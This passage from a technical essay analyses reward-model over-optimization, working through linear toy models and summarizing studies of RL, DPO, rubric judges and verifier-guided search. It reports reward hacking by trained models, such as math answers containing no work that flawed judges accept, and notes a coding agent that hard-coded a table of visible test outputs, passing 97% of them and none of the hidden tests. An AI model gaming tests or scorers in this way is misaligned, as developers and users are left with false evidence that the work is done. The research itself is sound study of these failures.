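This is a crude picture of a reward model, but Yu and colleagues also use a linear model in their theory, partly because many reward models consist of a linear layer on top of a pretrained network.

Independent sampling tries 100 random directions in this space and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a variance of 2, because the true reward and the error each contribute 1. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 3.5 points, split equally between true reward and error.

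An adaptive search uses its 100 queries to score 100 features one at a time. Each score is the scorer's weight for that feature. The search then builds one answer that includes each feature in proportion to its score, with a negative amount if the score was negative, and shrinks the answer to length 1. Its proxy score is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Since each squared weight averages 2, this comes to

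√(100 × 2) ≈ 14.1.

To get the true reward, we multiply each feature's true weight by the scorer's weight, add up the products, and divide by 14.1 to restore the length. Each product averages 1 because the error is independent of the true weight, so the sum over 100 features is about 100 and the true reward is about 7.1. The other 7.1 points are error.

With the same number of queries, the adaptive search gains four times as much error and true reward as independent sampling. In general, the gain from k queries grows as √k for the adaptive search and at most as √(2 ln k) for independent sampling. To average 14.1 points, independent sampling would need at least e⁵⁰ draws, or about 5 × 10²¹.

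The advantage comes from using all the scores to build a new candidate, and it doesn't require testing features one at a time. Suppose a search scored the same 100 random directions as independent sampling, then added them together in proportion to their scores. It would also reach about 14 points, because random directions in so large a space hardly overlap. Independent sampling would get the same 100 scores but use only the highest. The search's only adaptive step is the final combination. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) likewise points out that a single adaptive step is enough to overfit a reused dataset. Its example is an analyst who measures attributes separately and then combines them into one linear model that badly overfits. Majority-vote attacks on competition leaderboards use similar arithmetic.

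Reinforcement learning combines features more gradually. If bullet points and a confident tone each tend to raise the score, training makes both more common, and the policy starts to write confident bulleted answers even if the reference policy rarely combined the two. Real features interact, so their effects won't simply add up. For example, a reward model may raise an answer's score for one joke but lower it for five. The √k growth illustrates how much the unused scores can help, but it doesn't predict the gain for a particular scorer.

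### Equal harm at an equal score

In the linear example, error makes up half of the proxy gain for both methods, as the formula for independent Gaussian signal and noise predicts. The adaptive answer has more error only because its score is higher. Scaled back to a score of 3.5, it would have 1.8 points of true reward and 1.8 points of error, the same as the best of 100 random directions.

The cost of having an imperfect scorer is also proportionally the same. With a perfect scorer, the adaptive search would gain 10 points of true reward, and independent sampling would gain 2.5. The actual gains of 7.1 and 1.8 are both 71% of that. Yu and colleagues derive the same kind of result for best-of-n. In their model, the scorer is right about the features that matter to people but also rewards features that don't matter. If ρ is the standard deviation of the scores due to irrelevant features, divided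 by the standard deviation of the true reward, best-of-n gains

1/√(1 + ρ²)

of what a perfect scorer would allow. For ρ = 1 this is 71%, and the fraction is the same for every n.

Whether a faster search is more harmful depends on how the developer decides when to stop. If the developer stops at a chosen proxy score, the adaptive search would only reduce the number of queries needed. It would carry more risk if the developer stops after a chosen number of queries, because it would reach a much higher proxy score by then. In the linear example, though, pushing the proxy score higher always helps.

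### Leaving the region where the scorer was trained

Raising the score further stops helping when the true reward has a limit that the scorer doesn't reflect. For example, people may like a moderately confident tone but dislike an answer that states everything with certainty. If the training comparisons contain only moderate answers, the scorer can learn that confidence is good but not when it becomes excessive.

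A small change to the linear example produces this effect. Suppose the reference policy writes answers whose 10,000 features vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An ordinary answer then has a squared length close to 1, and its score has the same variance as that of a random direction. Suppose also that the true reward is reduced by 10 times the amount by which an answer's squared length exceeds 1. The scorer does not capture this penalty at all, but the penalty accounts for only about 2% of the variation in true reward among ordinary answers.

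Independent sampling still picks the best of a number of ordinary answers. The adaptive search again scores 100 features and combines them, but it then shifts ordinary answers by a distance r in the combined direction. On average the proxy score rises by 14.1r, and the true reward changes by

7.1r − 10r².

| Search | Proxy gain | True gain before penalty | Penalty | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
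| Best of 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | less than 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Best of a million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.02 | 3.4 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.35 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, r = 1 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 10 | −2.9 |

The adaptive search now does worse than independent sampling even at the same proxy score. To gain 3.5 points, it shifts 100 features by about 2.5 standard deviations each. The best of 100 ordinary answers gains as much from differences averaging about 0.025 standard deviations across all 10,000 features, so it still looks like an ordinary answer. As the adaptive search continues, its true reward peaks at a proxy gain of 5, falls back to its starting value at a gain of 10, and then drops below it. The true reward from independent sampling would eventually decline too, but only at proxy scores that no realistic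 number of draws could reach.

Part of the problem is that the adaptive search relies too heavily on the 1% of features it has learned about. If it scored all 10,000, it could gain 3.5 points with a shift of only 0.025 and a penalty of less than 0.01. At a given proxy score, the penalty is inversely proportional to the number of features the search combines. Adaptive search is therefore most dangerous at a given score when it finds a few features that the scorer rewards and keeps increasing them. With broader feedback, it could match independent sampling at modest scores, but nothing would stop it from continuing to extreme scores.

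At a proxy gain of 3.5, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 3.6 nats for best-of-100 and about 310 nats for the adaptive search. The example's many features exaggerate this gap, but Gao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction experimentally. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Equal steps in one direction also produce quadratic growth in the linear example, where the divergence is 5,000r².

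The true reward in the example can also be written as a multiple of √KL minus a multiple of KL. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to their best-of-n results. They attribute the subtracted term mainly to the scorer's failures on answers outside its training distribution. For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better. Its subtracted term is proportional to √KL × ln √KL, which grows more slowly than KL, so a penalty proportional to KL is too simple a description of those runs.

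The missed penalty is a systematic error because no linear function of the features can represent a penalty on length, however many ordinary answers the scorer learns from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the policy moves away from the outputs the scorer learned from.

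Ordinary validation might not reveal the problem either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives two common answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. The scorer ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the third, which is the worst. On random pairs of different answers, it would still choose correctly about 92% of the time, because it errs only on pairs that include the third answer, the one strong optimization would select.

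Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every text some probability, so best-of-n could in principle find any answer that training could. In practice, it usually finds only answers common enough to appear in n draws, whereas training can make a very rare behavior common. This is the main reason to expect adaptive search to reach answers on which the scorer is unreliable.

Distance from the reference policy is still only a rough guide to the danger. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely, equally good answers, where the scorer overrates the second by one point, so the reference policy's average error is 0.33. A policy that shifts most of its probability to the first answer is 0.28 nats away and has an average error of 0.15. Another policy is only 0.013 nats away, but it gives the second answer more often and has an average error of 0.4. A scorer can also be wrong about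 common answers. When Wahi changes the five-answer example so that the scorer overrates the most common answer, which is also the worst, a single round of best-of-2 lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

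## Measurements from reinforcement learning against a fixed scorer

When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n in 2022, reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher true reward at the same proxy score, even though it can move a language model much further from its starting point. More recent experiments with language-model judges follow individual errors through training. They show how a rare error can become common in a model's answers until it dominates them, and that researchers can often predict which error will spread first.

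### Two curves for over-optimization

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. In each pair of answers, it labeled the one it scored higher as the better answer. The team trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. At this stage, they used the gold scorer only to check the results.

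In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The team found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at very small divergences, where its slope is infinite.

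Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A developer who overshoots the peak by a given factor therefore loses a smaller part of the gain with reinforcement learning.

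In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the scorer grew, while α hardly changed, so with larger scorers the gold score peaked at a higher value and at a greater divergence. Policy size mattered less than the team had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The team tested only two policy sizes and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

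In these runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. The team cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked similar at equal proxy scores, but reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores. It therefore needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, though its gold score later peaked slightly higher.

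In the linear example with a hidden penalty, adaptive search did clearly worse at equal proxy scores because it pushed a few features too far. That didn't happen here, possibly because PPO gets feedback on many prompts and can improve many features a little, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The published comparison also cuts off the reinforcement-learning curves at a proxy score of 1.6, so it provides little evidence about more extreme optimization.

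Gao and colleagues did not match the number of queries across methods, so their comparison can't show which method exploits a scorer faster per query. The calculations predict the largest difference on that measure.

The gold scorer is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. Errors that the gold scorer shares with its proxies don't show up as over-optimization in this kind of experiment.

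### How much more data helps

Training the proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of adding comparisons.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score. This peak score closely followed a straight line in √(log M). If the trend continued, matching the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing M to about 1.2 billion. When they added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, a straight line in log M fitted the smallest proxy's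 results about as well as one in √(log M).

Their theory explains the slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if the answers' true rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about other answers. Choosing the best of 2M Gaussian rewards gains at most about σ√(2 ln(2M)), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Divergence beyond about ln(2M) nats then brings no further benefit. The independence assumption is crude, since real reward models do generalize to new answers. The theory also assumes an ideal scorer that returns the expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a scorer, the true reward levels off but never falls, so the theory explains the ceiling but not the decline.

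Aouad and colleagues found the same growth for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers among 8,192 samples from the reference policy. This method can only choose among answers the reference policy has already written, so it doesn't test what happens when training makes the model write new ones.

### Over-optimization without new queries

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), have no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, and the model serves as its own scorer. Its implicit score for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before training. Training raises the score of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

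In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on a summarization task, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Most runs with a loose limit on divergence peaked in the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so with IPO. The curve that Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, though a parabola in d fitted them about equally well.

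These methods train on a fixed set of answers and never request a score for a new one, so the search isn't adaptive, yet the model still over-optimizes. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose that one annotator prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and no one has compared either with C. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their new probabilities. A model that gives A and B half of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% of the time and C 98% of the time, even though the data contains no evidence about C's quality. Training can thus lead a model to answers that its data doesn't cover, even when the model makes no queries.

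Feedback on new answers can even help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared IPO training on a fixed set of answers with a version that trains on pairs of the current model's own answers, judged by a preference model trained on the same comparisons. On four datasets, both versions improved and then declined, but the version with feedback did better at equal divergence and reached a higher peak. The team barely tuned that version, but pooled many settings for the fixed-data one. The version with feedback also used more computation, and the team did not try to equalize this.

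The reason for adaptive training's advantage is unclear. Neither broader coverage nor better answers in the dataset convincingly explained it, and Tang and colleagues emphasize the role of sampling from the current model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of it to the separate preference model. Under either explanation, adaptive training got more true reward from the same human comparisons, as it did in the linear example before the hidden penalty became dominant.

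### False credit in rubric training

Gold scores measure a policy's overall performance but don't identify what it has learned to exploit. Rubrics give more detail. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about a drug, one criterion might be that the answer names the main side effects. A language-model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

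Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In each field they ran the same training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers by the same rubrics but did not influence training. A medical run made five passes through about 12,500 questions, with 16 answers per question on each pass, so the judge scored roughly a million answers.

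Every 25 training steps, the team had the current model answer 300 test questions and calculated an exploitation rate:

1. Find every criterion that the training judge counts as met now but did not count as met 25 steps earlier.
2. Among these, find the ones that all three panel members reject.
3. Divide the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

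Suppose that the judge newly credits an answer with one criterion of weight 3 and another of weight 2, and the whole panel rejects the second. The rate is then 2/5, or 40%. Criteria that the judge had already credited 25 steps earlier don't count, so the rate measures what the model has recently gained. The results were:

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
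|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward leveled off. With the strong judge, the two rose together.

The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its starting level. The model writes a new answer at each check, so a borderline criterion can switch from unmet to met by chance, and some of those switches will be judging errors. That may be why even the strong judge's rate was well above its ordinary error rate. The rate can also rise without false credit increasing. If a model gained 39 points of false credit and 61 of real credit in one period, then 39 and 21 in a later one, the rate would go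 from 39% to 65%. The panel's reward leveled off, which suggests that part of the rise came from smaller real gains. Even in that case, the model still gets most of its new reward for things it hasn't done.

A separate test supports the conclusion that quality suffered. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement. The panel rated answers from models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as better, but under the weak judge these models' exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These repeated findings matter because the team had the resources for only one training run per setting.

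The paper calls its rates lower bounds because a criterion counts as falsely credited only if the whole panel rejects it. This holds relative to the panel, but the panel also makes mistakes. On answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 on macro-F1, a 0-to-100 measure of agreement. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the strong judge scored about 80 in both. Judges that differed by only four to six points on ordinary answers from other models held up very differently under training.

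Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of false credit by cause. In 36% the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, in 35% the judge gave credit for something that the answer never stated, and in 29% the judge accepted a loose match. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This looks much more like systematic error than accidents of a particular judge's training data. Evaluators who ignored the rubrics still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge, so using a stronger judge didn't solve every problem.

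### Which error spreads first

A judge may have many flaws that a model never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a model's answer to a math problem with the correct one and return a verdict of right or wrong. They examined 14 kinds of response that contain no work on the problem but that some judges accept anyway. Their prediction rests on the exposure of each flaw:

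exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

Exposure is the number of rewards that answers with a given flaw would earn in one step if the model didn't change. In one run, 2.1% of the starting model's answers had one flaw, and the judge accepted 61% of them. Another flaw appeared in 0.6% of the answers, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposure was 3.3 for the first flaw and 1.4 for the second. The model exploited the more common flaw first, starting at step 60, even though the judge accepted the other at a higher rate.

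The ordinary model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for any of them to spread. The team fine-tuned it on 2,000 answers, replacing some with flawed ones so that each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares so that every flaw appeared at every level, regardless of which judges accepted it. They then trained the models for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. A flaw counted as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

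Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the starting model produced most often in only 2. Lyu and colleagues then trained six more models in which they had planted two flaws, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of these two simpler measures gave different predictions, and they recorded their forecasts before training. The forecasts based on exposure were correct for all six models.

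A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's normal answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. Fine-tuning had made it more likely to accept some of the flaws.

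### From a rare error to a common one

In the main runs, the model received between 234 and 804 rewards for a flaw before the flaw counted as exploited. Each reward makes similar answers slightly more likely, so the next batches contain more of them and earn more rewards. For the 12 winning flaws, the model collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the initial rate before they counted as exploited. The time a flaw took to reach that point was almost inversely proportional to its exposure. According to the team's fitted formula, a flaw with an exposure of 2 should reach it after about 138 steps, and one with an exposure of 4 after about 67.

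Independent sampling lacks this feedback. In the run with the 2.1% flaw, the judge accepted about 22% of the starting model's answers. If a developer had drawn the same number of answers, 76,800, from that model without training it and kept those the judge accepted, about 1,000 of the accepted answers, or roughly 6%, would have had the flaw. That share would stay the same however many answers the model wrote. In training, a flaw that the judge accepts can spread to most of each batch.

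After one flaw takes over, another can replace it. The algorithm rewards an answer only for beating the average of its group. When most answers in a group contain a flaw that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the average approaches 61%, so a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an advantage. In three of four runs with two such flaws, the one the judge accepted more often spread later and had replaced the other by step 300. A flaw's starting frequency therefore matters most early in training, but how often the judge accepts it matters more as training continues, provided that the model still produces it occasionally.

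Blocking one flaw gained little time. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning flaw, another flaw took hold only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, but this didn't change which flaw won.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The team trained the model in 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. One run in each pair used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The model exploited a flaw in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy runs. The judges accepted 14.7% of the flawed answers in both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

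The difference comes from the way the algorithm compares answers. As in the DeepSeek training, it standardizes each reward within a group of answers to the same problem, here eight of them. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight, the standardized reward of each accepted answer, called its advantage, is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.5 when it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.35 when the judge accepts seven. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted flaw received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard problems.

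Rejected answers also affect training, because they get a negative advantage. Answers with a flaw that the judge accepts 61% of the time do far better than average on a hard problem but slightly worse than average on an easy one, so training on easy problems tends to make the flaw rarer. This explains how some flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread on easy problems, while others with exposures of about 2 spread on hard ones. When Lyu and colleagues included the average acceptance rate in their score, the score separated exploited from unexploited flaws better than exposure alone. The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

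All of these runs used one small model, short training and flaws that the researchers already knew. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not fully independent. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model that exploits its scorer more often before training doesn't necessarily reach heavy exploitation sooner, which fits the finding that frequency alone is a poor predictor. It also finds that changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per prompt can greatly change when the same starting model begins exploiting. A flaw may therefore need far more or far fewer rewards in another training setup than the few hundred it needed in the math experiments.

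## Measurements from search at answer time

Search at answer time leaves the language model unchanged and uses scores to guide how it writes one answer or program. In mathematics, searches that always keep the highest-scoring partial answers can do worse than independent sampling, mainly because they discard partial answers that could still have led to a correct solution. In programming, visible test scores can rise while hidden test scores lag, but no search strategy is consistently worse than the others. None of these experiments varies only whether earlier scores influence later candidates, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from adaptivity.

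### Beam search against repeated sampling

Beam search, a simple form of tree search, develops several partial answers at once. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, applied it to math problems with 7-billion-parameter language models. At each step, the model wrote eight possible continuations of every partial solution, and a verifier, a scorer trained to judge reasoning, rated them all. The search kept the b highest-rated and continued from those until it had b complete solutions.

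The team tried a process reward model and an outcome value model as verifiers. The outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They compared the search with b solutions sampled independently from the same language model, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions was correct.

With one solution per problem, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for some MATH difficulty levels. "Unfamiliar" means the training data contained no problems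 from that level.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | Process model, 1 | Process model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, search did worse on unfamiliar problems, but only by one or two points with the process model. The team also withheld these problems from the language model's training, so the verifier may not be the only cause of the gap.

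Comparing the search with repeated sampling at equal numbers of complete solutions ignores a large difference in computation. The search generates eight versions of every step to produce one solution, so it would be fairer to compare each of its solutions with about eight independent ones. The equal-count comparison therefore exaggerates the search's early lead and probably understates its deficit at 32 solutions. The difference in queries is larger still. With 32 beams and eight-step solutions, the search uses 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 scores per problem. Repeated sampling uses none, because measuring coverage doesn't require choosing among the solutions.

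Coverage also favors variety, and solutions that grow from the same partial solution tend to be similar. Coverage is the right measure when a reliable check can find the correct solution afterwards, as in automatic theorem proving. A user who wants one answer needs a way to choose it, and choosing with the same verifier would expose repeated sampling to that verifier's errors too. Yu, Li and Wang acknowledge that they did not study the accuracy of a single chosen answer.

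In this experiment, the search mostly lost good answers that the scorer underrated, so the harm differs from over-optimization in best-of-n, where a bad answer wins because the scorer overrates it. The team had the language model complete each partial solution 4 or 16 times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures under the value model, the search at some step had at least one partial solution that could, and discarded all of them. This test is generous, since on MATH a partial solution passed if just one of 16 completions was right. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because beam search loses every answer that could have followed from an underrated partial solution, while best-of-n loses only the underrated answer itself.

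The search kept a good partial solution more often when it relied less on the ranking and sampled candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. The improvement per selection step ranged from about 2 points on GSM8K to 12 on unfamiliar problems. The team did not measure how much these gains affected final coverage.

### Using scores as odds

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) built a complete search on this idea and measured the accuracy of the final answer. Their method samples one step at a time from the language model. It accepts the step with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. After five rejections, it picks one of the five rejected steps at random, again favoring higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and returns their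 most common answer.

They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on five sets of problems. MATH resembled the verifier's training data, while the other sets, including the science questions of ScienceQA, did not. Accuracy is in percent, and the averages cover all five sets:

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no verifier | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 587 |
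| 25 samples, vote weighted by verifier | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 12,337 |
| Beam search on predicted success, with vote | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

Beam search on step correctness was less accurate on average than a single unguided answer, although it generated 34 times as much text. It helped on MATH but lost 11 points on ScienceQA. One cause may be that a step can be correct without being useful. A model that restates the problem can get a high score for correctness while making no progress. In smaller tests with 100 problems per set, larger budgets eventually made this search less accurate on two sets outside the verifier's training data, starting at about three beams on ScienceQA and five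 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Sampling methods, including the weighted vote over independent solutions, were more stable.

These results come closer to comparing adaptive and independent search with the same scorer. The weighted vote and the new method could each consider up to 25 candidates per step. The new method also used a second score, but with step correctness alone it still averaged 61.8%, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote. Using scores during the search can therefore improve the final answer even when the scorer is imperfect. The two methods also differ in how they vote, so the 2.4-point gain is not purely an effect of adaptivity.

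Sampling in proportion to scores does not remove the problem of long answers. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which an answer is a string of the letters a, b and c, and all strings without a c are equally good. The verifier is exact except that it overrates partial strings ending in a by a fraction ε. A search that picks each letter in proportion to its score then chooses a with probability

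(1 + ε)/(2 + ε)

instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, a string of 1,000 letters contains 524 a's on average instead of 500. That is 1.5 standard deviations too many, although no score is off by more than 10%. For small errors, the distortion grows in proportion to ε times the square root of the answer's length.

Their remedy is to let the search delete its latest step as well as add new ones. The odds of moving to a longer partial answer are proportional to that answer's score times its probability under the language model. The odds of deleting the latest step are proportional to the current partial answer's score. The search therefore enters an overrated partial answer too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two effects cancel. If the scores of partial answers are wrong by at most a constant factor and those of complete answers are exact, the search can sample complete answers in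 proportions as close to the right ones as desired. The number of steps the basic version needs grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length.

The second condition is a serious restriction for reward models because they also misjudge complete answers. Backtracking stops errors from building up, but it can't correct a wrong final score.

Rohatgi and colleagues compared backtracking with two other methods on strings of balanced brackets, using roughly equal numbers of queries to the language model. No setting of the other two methods produced strings that were both more accurate and more varied than those from backtracking. Those methods also used scores to choose each block of text, so the test compares adaptive searches with one another.

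### Coding agents and hidden tests

Programs allow a more direct check because developers can keep some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests for individual features. The hidden tests combined these features in ways the specification required. For a database, a visible test might check grouping, while a hidden one might group the result of joining two tables. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the reward hacking gap.

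The researchers combined the agents with three search strategies. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and usually extends the most promising one. Linear always revises the latest program and returns the last one. Autoresearch also revises one program at a time but keeps the best version so far. All three are adaptive, so the experiment did not test independent sampling. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three of the four co-wrote the paper that introduced it.

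The strategies did not rank consistently across the agents. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strategy matters less than the underlying model's ability.

More search did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the average gap in the middle half of runs started fairly small and grew in later steps. It also grew with AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap often widened as the search continued.

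Part of the gap between visible and hidden test scores arises because combining features is harder than implementing them one by one. An agent that honestly tries and fails will have a gap even without exploiting the tests, so the gap's growth during a search is better evidence of over-optimization than its size. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces that didn't work together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on a C compiler task.

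In one run, Codex, working under AIDE, wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table over the compiler. Best-of-n would have made the same choice between these two programs, so the selection isn't evidence about the effect of adaptivity. Measuring that effect would require checking whether independent attempts produce the table as often, which the experiment didn't do.

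### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs, asks a language model to modify the better ones, and scores the results. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 such runs. For ten programming-contest problems, they rescored each run's successive best programs on the contest organizers' private tests. They counted a run as overfitting if its public score rose while its private score fell.

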